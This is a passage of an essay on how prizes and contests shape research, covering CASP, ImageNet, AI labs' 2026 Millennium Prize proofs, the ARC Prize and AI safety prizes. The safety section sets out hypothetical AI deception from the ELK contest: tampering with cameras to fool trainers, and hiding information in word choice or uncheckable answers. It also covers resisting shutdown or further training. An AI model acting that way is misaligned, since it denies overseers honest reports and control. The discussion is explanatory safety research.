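The ImageNet challenge, an annual image-recognition contest held from 2010 to 2017, had much the same effect as CASP, and its signal value is easier to see. Entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then classified others whose labels the organisers kept secret. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used a neural network and got 15.3% wrong, while the next best entry got 26.2% wrong. (An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five guesses.) Most rivals soon changed to neural networks, and Google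 bought the three researchers' new company the following year. ImageNet had a more serious problem, however, because its organisers also created the training data, so it is hard to separate the influence of the contest from that of the photographs.

Between contests, ImageNet let teams test their programs against the secret labels up to twice a week. In 2015 the organisers found that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used extra accounts to make about 200 submissions in six months, and they barred the team for a year. Repeated scoring helps a team because some versions of its program do better by luck. With 100,000 test images and an error rate of 5%, the best of 200 equally good programs could appear up to about 0.2 percentage points better than it was, which may be enough to change the order at the top. CASP avoids this by using new proteins in every round and withholding the scores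 until entrants have finished.

However, new targets make it harder to compare one round with the next. Predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, scored higher in 2024 than in 2022, but the targets may have been slightly easier. To help with comparison, CASP16 included results from public servers running AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3.

Predictions are now good enough to sometimes reveal small mistakes in the experiments that supply the reference answers, and in 2024 an assessor suggested possible improvements to three of the experimental structures. A judge cannot measure an entrant's error more precisely than the reference allows, as with the longitude of Jamaica.

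### After one entrant dominates

Other groups kept competing in CASP after AlphaFold's crushing win, though it could have persuaded them to give up. Nature's *After AlphaFold* (2022) described that year's contest, CASP15, as still in AlphaFold's "long shadow". DeepMind did not enter, but other groups used its program, and predictions of protein complexes improved enormously. Outsiders could run and modify AlphaFold2, so its success gave them a better starting point as well as a stronger rival.

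Participation in CASP has remained strong. In CASP16, 110 research groups from 22 countries used 200 methods and made more than 128,000 submissions. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 in numbers* (2026) lists 269 registrations (195 expert groups and 74 automatic servers). One laboratory can register several methods, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 110 research groups in CASP16.

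The variety of methods has declined more than the number of entrants. Most methods in CASP16, and nearly all the successful ones, used some version of AlphaFold. The best group on single proteins, Yang-Server, did only slightly better than AlphaFold3, mainly because it had fewer bad failures. Scores for single proteins hardly rose between 2022 and 2024, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think predictions for most of these proteins are already as accurate as experimental error allows.

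Entrants had more room to compete on complexes between antibodies and the molecules they bind. One academic group combined AlphaFold with an older method based on physics and did impressively well, though its predictions were poor for three of the eight complexes. Another group, MassiveFold, gave all entrants about 8,000 ready-made predictions for many of the contest's targets. This did not generally improve the best results, but it helped some weaker groups, which might have lacked the computing power to make their own.

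The organisers responded to AlphaFold's success by changing the targets. In their call for CASP17, they say that a protein AlphaFold3 predicts well is probably too easy. The 2026 round therefore concentrated on antibodies and other immune complexes, drug-like molecules, RNA, proteins that change shape, and unusually difficult proteins. This leaves academic groups a chance to win, but good targets are harder to obtain, and biologists will learn less from the scores about how well the methods work on ordinary proteins.

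Entrants made their predictions for CASP17 between May and early September 2026, and the conference was due to open in Rome on 30 November. That day Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin had come first in several tasks, including those for single proteins and immune complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the most promising result.

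The report came from the supercomputing centre and gives ranks but no accuracy figures. The immune complexes are the most interesting case because earlier methods often failed on them. A team could rank first there with predictions still too inaccurate to use, so the published scores matter more than the rankings.

### Paying for a contest with no purse

CASP pays no prizes, but it needs money to collect targets, check tens of thousands of files and maintain its website. The US National Institutes of Health paid for most of this through a grant that began in 2012. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2024) records an award of $638,990 for fiscal year 2024. At that rate, a two-year round costs about $1.3 million, or less than $12,000 for each of the 110 groups in CASP16. DARPA spent six times as much on running its 2005 race as a CASP round costs.

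The figure leaves out much donated work. In 2024, 56 experimental groups supplied the targets, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that CASP could not function without the "enormous amount of work" its assessors do. The experimenters and assessors also work for a kind of recognition, in the form of papers and the respect of their field. A sponsor who copied CASP in a field without such a community might have to pay them.

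The grant period ended on 31 May 2025. That July the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *Message Board* (2025) said that CASP had run into funding difficulties and that Google DeepMind had made a one-time, unrestricted gift to keep it going until longer-term funding arrived. The notice did not give the amount. In 2026 the CASP website still named NIGMS as its sponsor. Federal funding may have resumed, or the page may be out of date.

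DeepMind's gift kept the contest running, but it also made the organisers dependent for a time on the company whose programs they use as a benchmark. Jumper was on CASP's scientific advisory board, but so was Baker, whose group had come second to AlphaFold2. Blind scoring limits what any donor could gain, and the organisers have since looked for proteins that AlphaFold3 gets wrong, which does not favour DeepMind. Even so, entrants have more reason to trust a ranking that is not funded by a company it may rank. Donors who want their name on a prize may be less interested in paying for staff and servers, so a contest without a purse needs reliable funding for its running costs.

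## Frontier labs and the Millennium Prize Problems

DeepMind competed in CASP when it offered no prize money. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems with a $1 million prize for each, but a frontier lab can easily spend more than that on a single attempt. In 2026 OpenAI solved one of the problems, and a mathematician at Anthropic solved another using the company's Claude model. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

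### The seven problems and their rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, announced the prizes in Paris on 24 May 2000. The problems are the Riemann hypothesis, the Poincaré conjecture, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, P versus NP, and questions about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids and the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. Mathematicians already considered them important, and the prizes made them better known to the public. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, called such questions "lighthouses" that attract researchers' efforts, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

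A solver cannot simply send the Institute a proof and collect the money. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board approved in 2018, set out a slower process:

1. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute publishes the solution. The Institute can relax the conditions on the publication if experts advise it that the solution is probably correct.
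2. Mathematicians have at least two years to examine the solution.
3. The Institute decides whether they generally accept it, looking at articles, conferences and awards, among other things.
4. If the Institute thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts on the problem.
5. After the committee reports, the Institute decides whether to pay and whom.

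The Institute does not explain its decisions, and it can keep its deliberations secret for 50 years. Harrison could argue that the 1714 Act entitled him to the longitude reward, but a mathematician could hardly make a similar claim, because under the rules the Institute only "may" award a prize, and its decisions are final.

Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems. Grigori Perelman, a Russian mathematician, posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 but never sent it to a journal. Others spent several years checking it and publishing the details. The Institute awarded him the prize in 2010, but he refused the money, as he had refused the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, four years earlier. Financial News' *OpenAI Solves Navier–Stokes Equations, One of the World’s Seven Major Mathematical Problems* (2026) describes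 him as known for living in seclusion.

Perelman was working on the conjecture before the prize existed, so the money is unlikely to have drawn him to it. He did care about credit, though. He said the award was unfair because Richard Hamilton, the American mathematician who developed the method Perelman used, had contributed no less than he had.

### OpenAI's attempt on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly could develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, tends to prevent this by smoothing out the motion. The Institute accepts an answer either way.

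OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how it found the answer. A new model, in training since 28 August, was doing unusually well at mathematics. On 1 September the company's researchers heard rumours that somebody had resolved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. They set the model to work on all the open ones and a few other well-known problems.

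Many copies of the model worked as agents in groups. Agents in the same group could message each other, and all of them could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI gave separate groups different versions of each problem, so some tried to prove that flows always stay smooth while others tried to show that flows can break down.

OpenAI also tried some easier problems, including the same question for a fluid with no viscosity and no outside force, which the Euler equations describe. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium Prize Problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It used Codex, its coding tool, to share each group's most useful ideas with the others.

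On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents reached a proof. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks. The speed grows without limit while the total energy stays finite. Large terms in the equations cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth throughout.

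This answers the official question, which allows an outside force. The proof leaves open whether a moving fluid could break down without one, because a fluid at rest with no force on it would stay at rest. Mathematicians may care about that question just as much, but the prize does not depend on it.

OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026) gives a rough check in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (small pieces of text) across all the problems, which would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. The true cost could be well above or below this, because the new model may cost more to run than Astra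 and OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers do, but it was almost certainly more than the prize money.

OpenAI says it started on 1 September because of the rumours and the improvement in its model. The prize money had not changed since 2000, so it cannot explain why OpenAI started then. A company with a much better model would probably have tried it on famous problems soon anyway, so the rumours may have affected the timing and scale of the attempt more than the decision to make it. The prize probably influenced which problems OpenAI chose, since the company used the Institute's list as its targets.

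### The dispute over credit

OpenAI later realised that the rumour concerned Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. The two had worked together for almost a year on a personal project, using both Claude and Codex. In August they proved that the Euler equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI had been racing to match a Navier–Stokes solution that the pair did not have, and learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof.

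Buckmaster complained that OpenAI was slow to tell him when it had started its effort. As Willison quotes him, the company eventually agreed that it had sent the first prompt after receiving information about his work. He and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex, and he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. He was also suspicious because OpenAI's proof used an outside force, an approach he and Alpöge had chosen and almost nobody else he knew was pursuing. He did not claim to know whether OpenAI had used their data.

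OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before it was public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says that data from the pair's use of its products, with identifying details removed, is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. It adds that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result, unlike theirs, involves no outside force. It also says that it offered to publish at the same time as the pair and to recognise their priority.

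The outside force is weak evidence of copying. OpenAI says it gave its agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow a force. The agents' Euler result also suggests that they could make progress on their own. But the drafts could still have affected the model through its training. An independent auditor could learn more by searching the training data for the drafts than by comparing the finished proofs.

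According to Willison, OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write a paper about OpenAI's result, but would not include Alpöge because he worked for a competitor. If this is right, OpenAI was willing to give much of the academic credit to a professor but not to a rival's employee, which suggests it cared more about signal value than about mathematicians' esteem. Customers and investors would care much more about which company's model had found the proof than about who wrote the paper.

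Voss (2026) reports in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that 25 Fields Medallists signed an open letter on 11 September criticising competing AI labs for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and the passing on of understanding. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone but raises questions about authorship and access to research tools. The proof paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the work together.

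### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and the hypothesis limits how wrong the formula can be. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million. It also limits the error for numbers too large to check directly.

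Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis earlier in the year. Claude failed but proved a smaller result along the way, which the company publicised. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the hypothesis. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that he released it as Lean code without a written paper. He posted it on his personal website, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026).

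The code runs to 17 million lines, or about 250,000 pages. A mathematician who read ten pages a day, 250 days a year, would need a century to read it. A computer can confirm that each step follows from the last, but extracting an argument that people can learn from will take much more work.

Alpöge described the result as "a loss of a principal guiding light" for him, as well as the start of something greater. Since he regrets losing the problem, he was presumably interested in more than the credit for solving it. Whatever his reasons, Anthropic can use the proof to show customers and recruits what its model can do.

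### What the Clay Institute requires beyond a checked proof

Two weeks later, the Clay Mathematics Institute responded in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but expected that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It acknowledged that computer checking was far less developed when it wrote the rules, but said that the principles behind the rules and the value of an unhurried evaluation still held.

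A Lean proof largely settles whether the theorem is correct, provided the code states the problem properly. The prize rules also require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance. Even if a journal published one of the two proofs tomorrow, the Institute could not award a prize before December 2028.

It is less clear whether the rules require human understanding. They refer to general acceptance, and mathematicians could accept a theorem because a computer had checked it, even if nobody could follow the argument. In its December statement, the Institute interprets the rules more strictly, describing acceptance as a result of understanding.

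There is a good case for that reading, since the Institute set up the prizes partly to deepen human understanding of mathematics, and a proof that nobody understands does little for that purpose. But if the Institute insists on understanding, solvers need to know what would count as enough. The Institute might, for example, ask for a written account that specialists can explain to each other without consulting the code. Its president, Martin Bridson, said it had not decided whether to award the Riemann prize. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) quotes him as saying the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

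Deciding who deserves credit may be harder than confirming that the proofs are correct. The rules let the Institute pay one person or divide the money among several solvers, but they do not mention AI systems. For the Riemann hypothesis, the candidates might include Alpöge, who directed the work, and the people at Anthropic who built the model. A mathematician who used an ordinary computer program would not normally share a prize with its developers, but an ordinary program doesn't find most of the argument.

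For Navier–Stokes, the Institute would also have to consider earlier research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years studying how fluids break down under an outside force. Buckmaster credits them with the basic idea behind his own work. Under its rules, the Institute must give special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others had already published, and it can include those people in the award. If OpenAI's proof depends on such insights, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could have a claim. But this rule would not help Buckmaster and Alpöge if their unpublished drafts had influenced the model. If the Institute cannot settle who deserves the credit, it may withhold the prize.

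OpenAI gave up little by deciding not to claim the prize. The Institute does not take submissions, so there was nothing to file, and any payment was at least two years away. By announcing its decision, the company could also avoid appearing to take money from mathematicians during a dispute with them.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

Frontier labs also compete when they cannot win any cash. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. The Olympiad offered them no prize money. XTX Markets, a trading firm, had offered $5 million for a model that reached gold standard, but only if its developers shared it publicly, and neither company did.

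The Olympiad's markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its own. OpenAI announced its score on 19 July, soon after the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. The timing of the announcements led to a quarrel. Demis Hassabis said his company had waited because the organisers wanted the students to be celebrated first. OpenAI said an organiser had asked it only to wait until the ceremony was over.

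The two-day gap affected which company the first news stories were about, but not which had done better, since both had the same score. Official marking made Google DeepMind's result more credible, but the company had to accept the organisers' timetable to have its work marked.

### Cash and rankings in the ARC Prize

The ARC Prize separates entrants who want cash from labs that want a ranking. It uses visual puzzles devised by the AI researcher François Chollet to test whether a system can solve new kinds of problems. In ARC-AGI-2 the puzzles are static grids, while in ARC-AGI-3 the system must explore a small game without being told its rules or goal.

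To win cash in 2026, entrants had to publish their code and methods, and their systems had to run without internet access. ARC Prize notes that this rules out systems that call commercial models such as GPT or Claude. It also tests the labs' models but ranks them on a separate leaderboard. The table uses the results announced on 4 December, as reported in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and the leaderboard scores in ARC Prize's *Results*.

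| | Cash contest | Labs' leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Nearly $1 million in total | A public ranking |
| Must publish methods | Yes | No |
| Best score on ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | 95.8% |
| Best score on ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% | 100%, or 81.2% on the standard setup |

The scores are not strictly comparable, because the entrants competing for cash had to work within tight computing limits. Even so, these entrants came close to the labs on ARC-AGI-2, and anyone can now use their methods. Yi-Chia Chen, who had the best score, won about $450,000 across the contest. No one claimed the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

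The larger purse may have helped attract entrants. The first prize for ARC-AGI-2 was $25,000 in 2025, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 1,455 teams and a top score of 24% for that year. For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offered $425,000. That year 8,466 teams entered, though this figure covers two contests and may count some teams twice. AI tools had also improved a great deal, so more people could build a serious entry. ARC Prize could learn how much the money mattered by asking teams that entered only in 2026 what had changed for them.

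The labs cared about the ranking even though it paid nothing. In July 2026 OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official test understated what its GPT-5.6 Sol model could do, because the model could not retain its earlier reasoning between moves. By November the leaderboard included runs with software adapted to each company's models.

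The choice of setup changed which lab came first. With the adapted software, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%. On the standard setup, Claude scored 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%. An organiser who wants labs to take a ranking seriously should settle details like the setup with them beforehand, because otherwise each lab will argue for the version it won.

Publishing a method would probably cost a frontier lab far more than any of these prizes would pay. The ARC Prize pays independent teams for open methods but gets only scores from the labs. Testing the labs' models is cheap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of that model's run at $26,000, about 6% of the first prize for ARC-AGI-2.

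### What the labs gained and what it cost

In all these cases the labs did without the prize money, so recognition is a better explanation of their behaviour, though it does not explain all their spending. OpenAI described its Navier–Stokes effort partly as a way to evaluate its new model, and a company needs hard problems for that whether or not it publishes the results. Some of the millions of dollars therefore paid for testing that OpenAI might have done anyway.

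A famous proof or a high reasoning score also helps a lab commercially, because it shows customers, recruits and investors that the lab sells powerful models. The labs' willingness to compete for this kind of recognition is therefore weaker evidence that they would compete over goals that don't help their sales, which may include safety.

The pressure around OpenAI's announcement also led Buckmaster and Alpöge to publish early. They had wanted to spend weeks making their proofs readable, and Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the papers. The Institute's two-year wait could not prevent this rush, because it delays only the prize money. OpenAI got most of its recognition on the day it announced the proof, since anyone could run the Lean code without waiting for the Institute.

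Secrecy may be a more lasting harm. Willison suggests that just knowing an unpublished solution exists might now lead someone to spend millions of dollars to get there first. Mathematicians who fear this have reason to avoid talking to colleagues, and perhaps to avoid the labs' tools. Axios says the central question of trust in the dispute is whether those tools are safe to use for unpublished work.

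Mathematicians could protect their priority by depositing a dated, sealed copy of a proof with an academy, as French scientists did for centuries. The deposit would show who had the result first without revealing it, so they could take their time writing the paper. A lab might still race after a rumour, but it would have less to gain if it knew it could only come second.

A contest with a fixed date can reduce the rush to finish, since nobody gains by being a day early. The Olympiad had a fixed date, but the labs still raced to announce their results. OpenAI had the problems and could hire its own markers, so the organisers could not make it wait. CASP avoids this race because entrants cannot work out their own scores early.

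## What prizes for AI safety research have produced so far

Prizes for AI safety research have been much smaller than the Millennium Prizes, which frontier labs did not need. Since 2017, the six programmes in the table have paid a total of about $780,000 to individuals and small teams.

| Programme | Entries | Awards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–18 | About 100 over four rounds | 17 | $60,000 |
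| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | 197 | 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–23 | 99 | 11 | $55,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–23 | 118 | 7 prizes and 5 honourable mentions | $66,000 |
| SafeBench, 2025 | Nearly 100 | 8 | $250,000 |
| Corrigibility prizes, 2026 | None needed | About a dozen teams | $75,000 |

### Whether the money led to new work

The AI Alignment Prize rewarded good published ideas on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran it, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano funded it. The first round went better than they expected. *From Announcement* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano) reports more than 40 entries in two months and a payout of $15,000 instead of the planned $5,000. The second round drew 37 entries. The third drew 12 participants (Mowshowitz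 and Slepnev, 2018), and the fourth drew 10 entries, after which the organisers ended the prize.

Entries may have dropped partly because people could submit several pieces in the early rounds but only one in the last. Even so, fewer entries should have made the prize more attractive, since each entrant had a better chance of winning. The average payment per entry rose from under $400 in the first round to $2,000 in the fourth, but participation still fell.

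In the discussion under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement* of the final results, Slepnev said he thought nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that prestige was the stronger incentive. But a prize with few entries has little prestige, so each weak round made the next one weaker. He also thought that novelty had attracted many people to the first rounds and then worn off. Another commenter suggested that beginners gave up when they saw how polished the winning entries were.

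The same discussion contains some evidence on whether the prize led to work that would not otherwise have been done. Without the prize, one researcher would probably not have written an essay setting out a research agenda, or would have written it much later. Another had stopped paying attention to the prize because most winners seemed to be people who would have done the work anyway. A winner in the third round had developed the idea in spare time, first for an application to a research centre and then for a statistics course. These are a handful of comments from people who chose to reply, but they persuaded Slepnev that the money would do more good as a steady subsidy for beginners and their mentors.

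One commenter disagreed, arguing that a prize has to run for more than a year before researchers plan around it. On this view, paying established people for work they would have done anyway is a cost of showing everyone else that the money is real. The organisers never tested this, because they announced each round separately and stopped after about a year.

### Judging theory that nobody has finished

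The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran its contest on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Consider trying the ELK contest* describes the standard example, in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A robber might take the diamond and tamper with the cameras so that the diamond still seems to be there. The people training the AI can see only the camera images, and the problem is to train it to say that the diamond is gone if it knows this. An AI that learned to say whatever those people would believe could score as well in training as an honest one.

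Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered money for progress towards solving ELK, since nobody had a solution. The organisers published a list of situations in which every known training method would fail. They promised $5,000 for any method that worked in every situation on the list, even if they could then think of a new situation in which it failed. A promising method that they had not considered, or one that they needed a new idea to defeat, could win $50,000.

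This rule gave entrants a fairly clear target, but applying it took a lot of judgement about how far-fetched each objection was. Many people proposed rewarding the AI when its answers helped a second AI with some task, since true answers ought to be useful. The organisers objected that the first AI could give false answers while hiding useful information in its choice of words. They thought this trick was almost always possible, so proposals that failed because of it got a $1,000 honourable mention. Some entrants blocked the trick by stripping out the wording. The AI might then hide its message in answers that nobody could check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The organisers thought this second objection needed a substantial extra assumption, so these entrants won full prizes, worth at least $4,000 more.

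Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* acknowledges that the organisers made "many fuzzy judgment calls", applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no time to correct mistakes. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the first 30 proposals earned $70,000, or about $2,300 each. The other 167 averaged about $1,200. Later entrants may have written weaker proposals, but their proposals also had to handle a longer list of situations, because the organisers added to it during the contest.

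No one won more than $20,000. The number and quality of the proposals surprised the organisers, but most explored approaches they had already considered, and entrants converged on the same ideas more than they had expected. Wright warned about such duplicated effort, though here it was partly deliberate, since a major purpose of the contest was to help newcomers understand the problem. The contest probably did more to introduce people to the problem than to solve it. The Alignment Research Center later centred its own approach to ELK on a different question, how to estimate things by presuming they are unrelated until there is evidence that they are connected.

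The AI Alignment Awards set two problems. One was goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads it astray in new situations. The other was to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. This is part of corrigibility, the wider property of accepting correction. The contest offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry and required no experience in the field. The largest prize it paid was $16,000, to Elliott Thornley, who proposed training an AI to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later.

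AI Alignment Awards published its judges' comments with the results. John Wentworth wrote that one $11,000 winner's proposal "isn't particularly promising", as its author recognised, but praised the author's understanding of the problem. Rewarding that understanding may be a sensible way to find talented people, but it makes the award more like a grant, because the sponsor is backing a person's potential.

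Proofs were easier to judge. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for showing that two reasonable requirements for an AI with a shutdown button contradict each other:

- If two actions make shutdown equally likely, the AI should prefer the one with the higher expected value.
- If one action is better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the AI should prefer it, however likely each action makes shutdown.

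The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how the contradiction arises.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 5 | 20 | 6.5 |
| C | 10% | 4 | 19 | 17.5 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first requirement makes the AI prefer A to B and C to D. The second makes it prefer B to C and D to A. It therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A, which is circular. A judge can check this in minutes without guessing whether the idea will lead anywhere. Nate Soares, another judge, expected the result to be useful for analysing other proposals, since each would have to give up one of the two requirements.

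### Contests with something to measure

Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize looked for tasks at which language models get worse as they get larger, which the organisers could measure. Larger models usually do better, so these exceptions might reveal that ordinary training encourages behaviour nobody wants. In one example, a model is told to finish a quotation that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write the familiar ending, "fonder", instead.

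McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Inverse Scaling* how they judged the entries. Crowd workers checked that the answers labelled correct really were. Anthropic and DeepMind then ran the tasks on private models, so an entrant could not win by picking examples that one public model happened to get wrong. Only the companies that owned the models could provide this form of blind assessment.

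The organisers offered $250,000, including a grand prize of $100,000 and five second prizes of $20,000 each, but awarded only 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. Many entries showed performance falling as models grew, but the larger prizes also required convincing evidence that the failure mattered in the real world, which the organisers did not find. Like the longitude reward, the prize combined a numerical test with a judgement about usefulness. Refusing to pay caused less controversy this time, perhaps because no entrant had spent decades on the work.

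Jason Wei and colleagues quickly tried the winning tasks on a larger Google model and found that performance began to recover on seven of the 11. On three of those seven, the largest version still did worse than the small ones. Some of the failures the contest rewarded therefore went away as models grew. The contest helped establish that a trend in small models may reverse in bigger ones, which its organisers had not asked entrants to show.

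SafeBench awarded prizes for benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to score. Three winners received $50,000 each, and five received $20,000 each. These prizes may have been easier to award than prizes for theory because judges can run a finished benchmark.

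At least one frontier lab has used one of the eight winners. Anthropic and the American and British AI safety institutes had already tested models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks, by the time it won, so the prize can't explain that use. A high score on Cybench means that a model is good at hacking, so a lab can use the test to detect danger but doesn't earn a better score by making a model safer. The tasks are fixed and will stop being informative once the best models solve nearly all of them. The Center for AI Safety didn't name any lab that used the other seven winners.

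The Misalignment Bounty of 2025 asked only for clear, reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing goals that nobody intended. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) received 295 submissions in five weeks and rewarded nine. Entrants could look for an example in an evening, which probably explains why this contest drew more entries than any of the theory contests.

### Paying for work already done

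Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to avoid some of these problems by choosing winners himself from existing research. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), he promised at least $200,000 for the year, split about equally between grants and prizes. He announced in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026) that the fund had given $27,000 in July and would now give another $48,000. The money went to about two dozen researchers. Harms planned to award more than $60,000 in December.

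These are recognition prizes. Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto won $14,000 for a paper dated October 2025, before the fund existed, so the award cannot have prompted it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) addresses the problem that an AI with a partly learned goal has a reason to resist further training, because it would achieve that goal better if nobody changed it. Hudson's method has the AI predict the reward it would get if it could block changes without effort. An AI that chooses actions based on this prediction gains nothing by making an effort to block changes. The paper later became a poster at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, so other experts also thought it worth presenting.

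Harms hopes that regular awards will lead researchers to aim for them, which is what the commenter on the AI Alignment Prize had recommended. The fund can't promise regular awards because its finances beyond 2026 are uncertain. Harms deliberately passed over Christiano, Soares and several other well-known contributors in favor of people who had not already "made it". That is a good use of a small amount of prize money, since a prize has the most signal value for people who are not yet well known.

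Harms acknowledges that one person's taste decides who wins. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, he compared his own views of the fund's grant applications with those of Anthropic's Claude model. In 21% of cases, they disagreed about whether the applicant was promising. After spending more time on these cases, Harms usually came to agree with Claude. A second judge, human or AI, would probably have changed some of the prize decisions too.

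### Who took part

Most winners whose affiliations are known were academics, students or members of small research groups. The Inverse Scaling Prize winners came from places such as Stanford, the University of Washington, the National University of Singapore and Cavendish Labs. One commenter who went through the AI Alignment Prize awards found no winner with a full-time project outside alignment, though a student who had won replied that they had worked on the winning idea in their spare time. Open rules brought in many beginners, but much of the money went to people who already had time for this kind of research.

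Frontier labs did not enter these contests themselves, but some of their researchers did. Tom Everitt, who had posts at the Australian National University and DeepMind, shared a $5,000 first prize in the second round of the AI Alignment Prize. The closest thing to a lab entry was a paper by Ethan Perez of Anthropic and three others on using language models to write tests for other models. It won $6,000 from the AI Alignment Awards. The organisers divided the money among Perez's three co-authors because he had advised the contest.

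The labs mostly helped run contests, as they later did in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. For the Inverse Scaling Prize, OpenAI gave entrants credits to use its models, and Anthropic and DeepMind ran tests.

A few entrants did not want public recognition. Under pseudonyms, "P" won $10,000 from the ELK prize and "The Floating Droid" won $5,000 from the Inverse Scaling Prize. They may have wanted the money, enjoyed the problem or valued the judges' private approval, but they gave up most of the prize's value as a signal. Others wanted to share the credit. David Dalrymple, who won $5,000 for an earlier ELK proposal, suggested passing a quarter of it to Scott Viteri because one of Viteri's comments had made him about twice as likely to have the idea.

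### Why most of the money goes to grants

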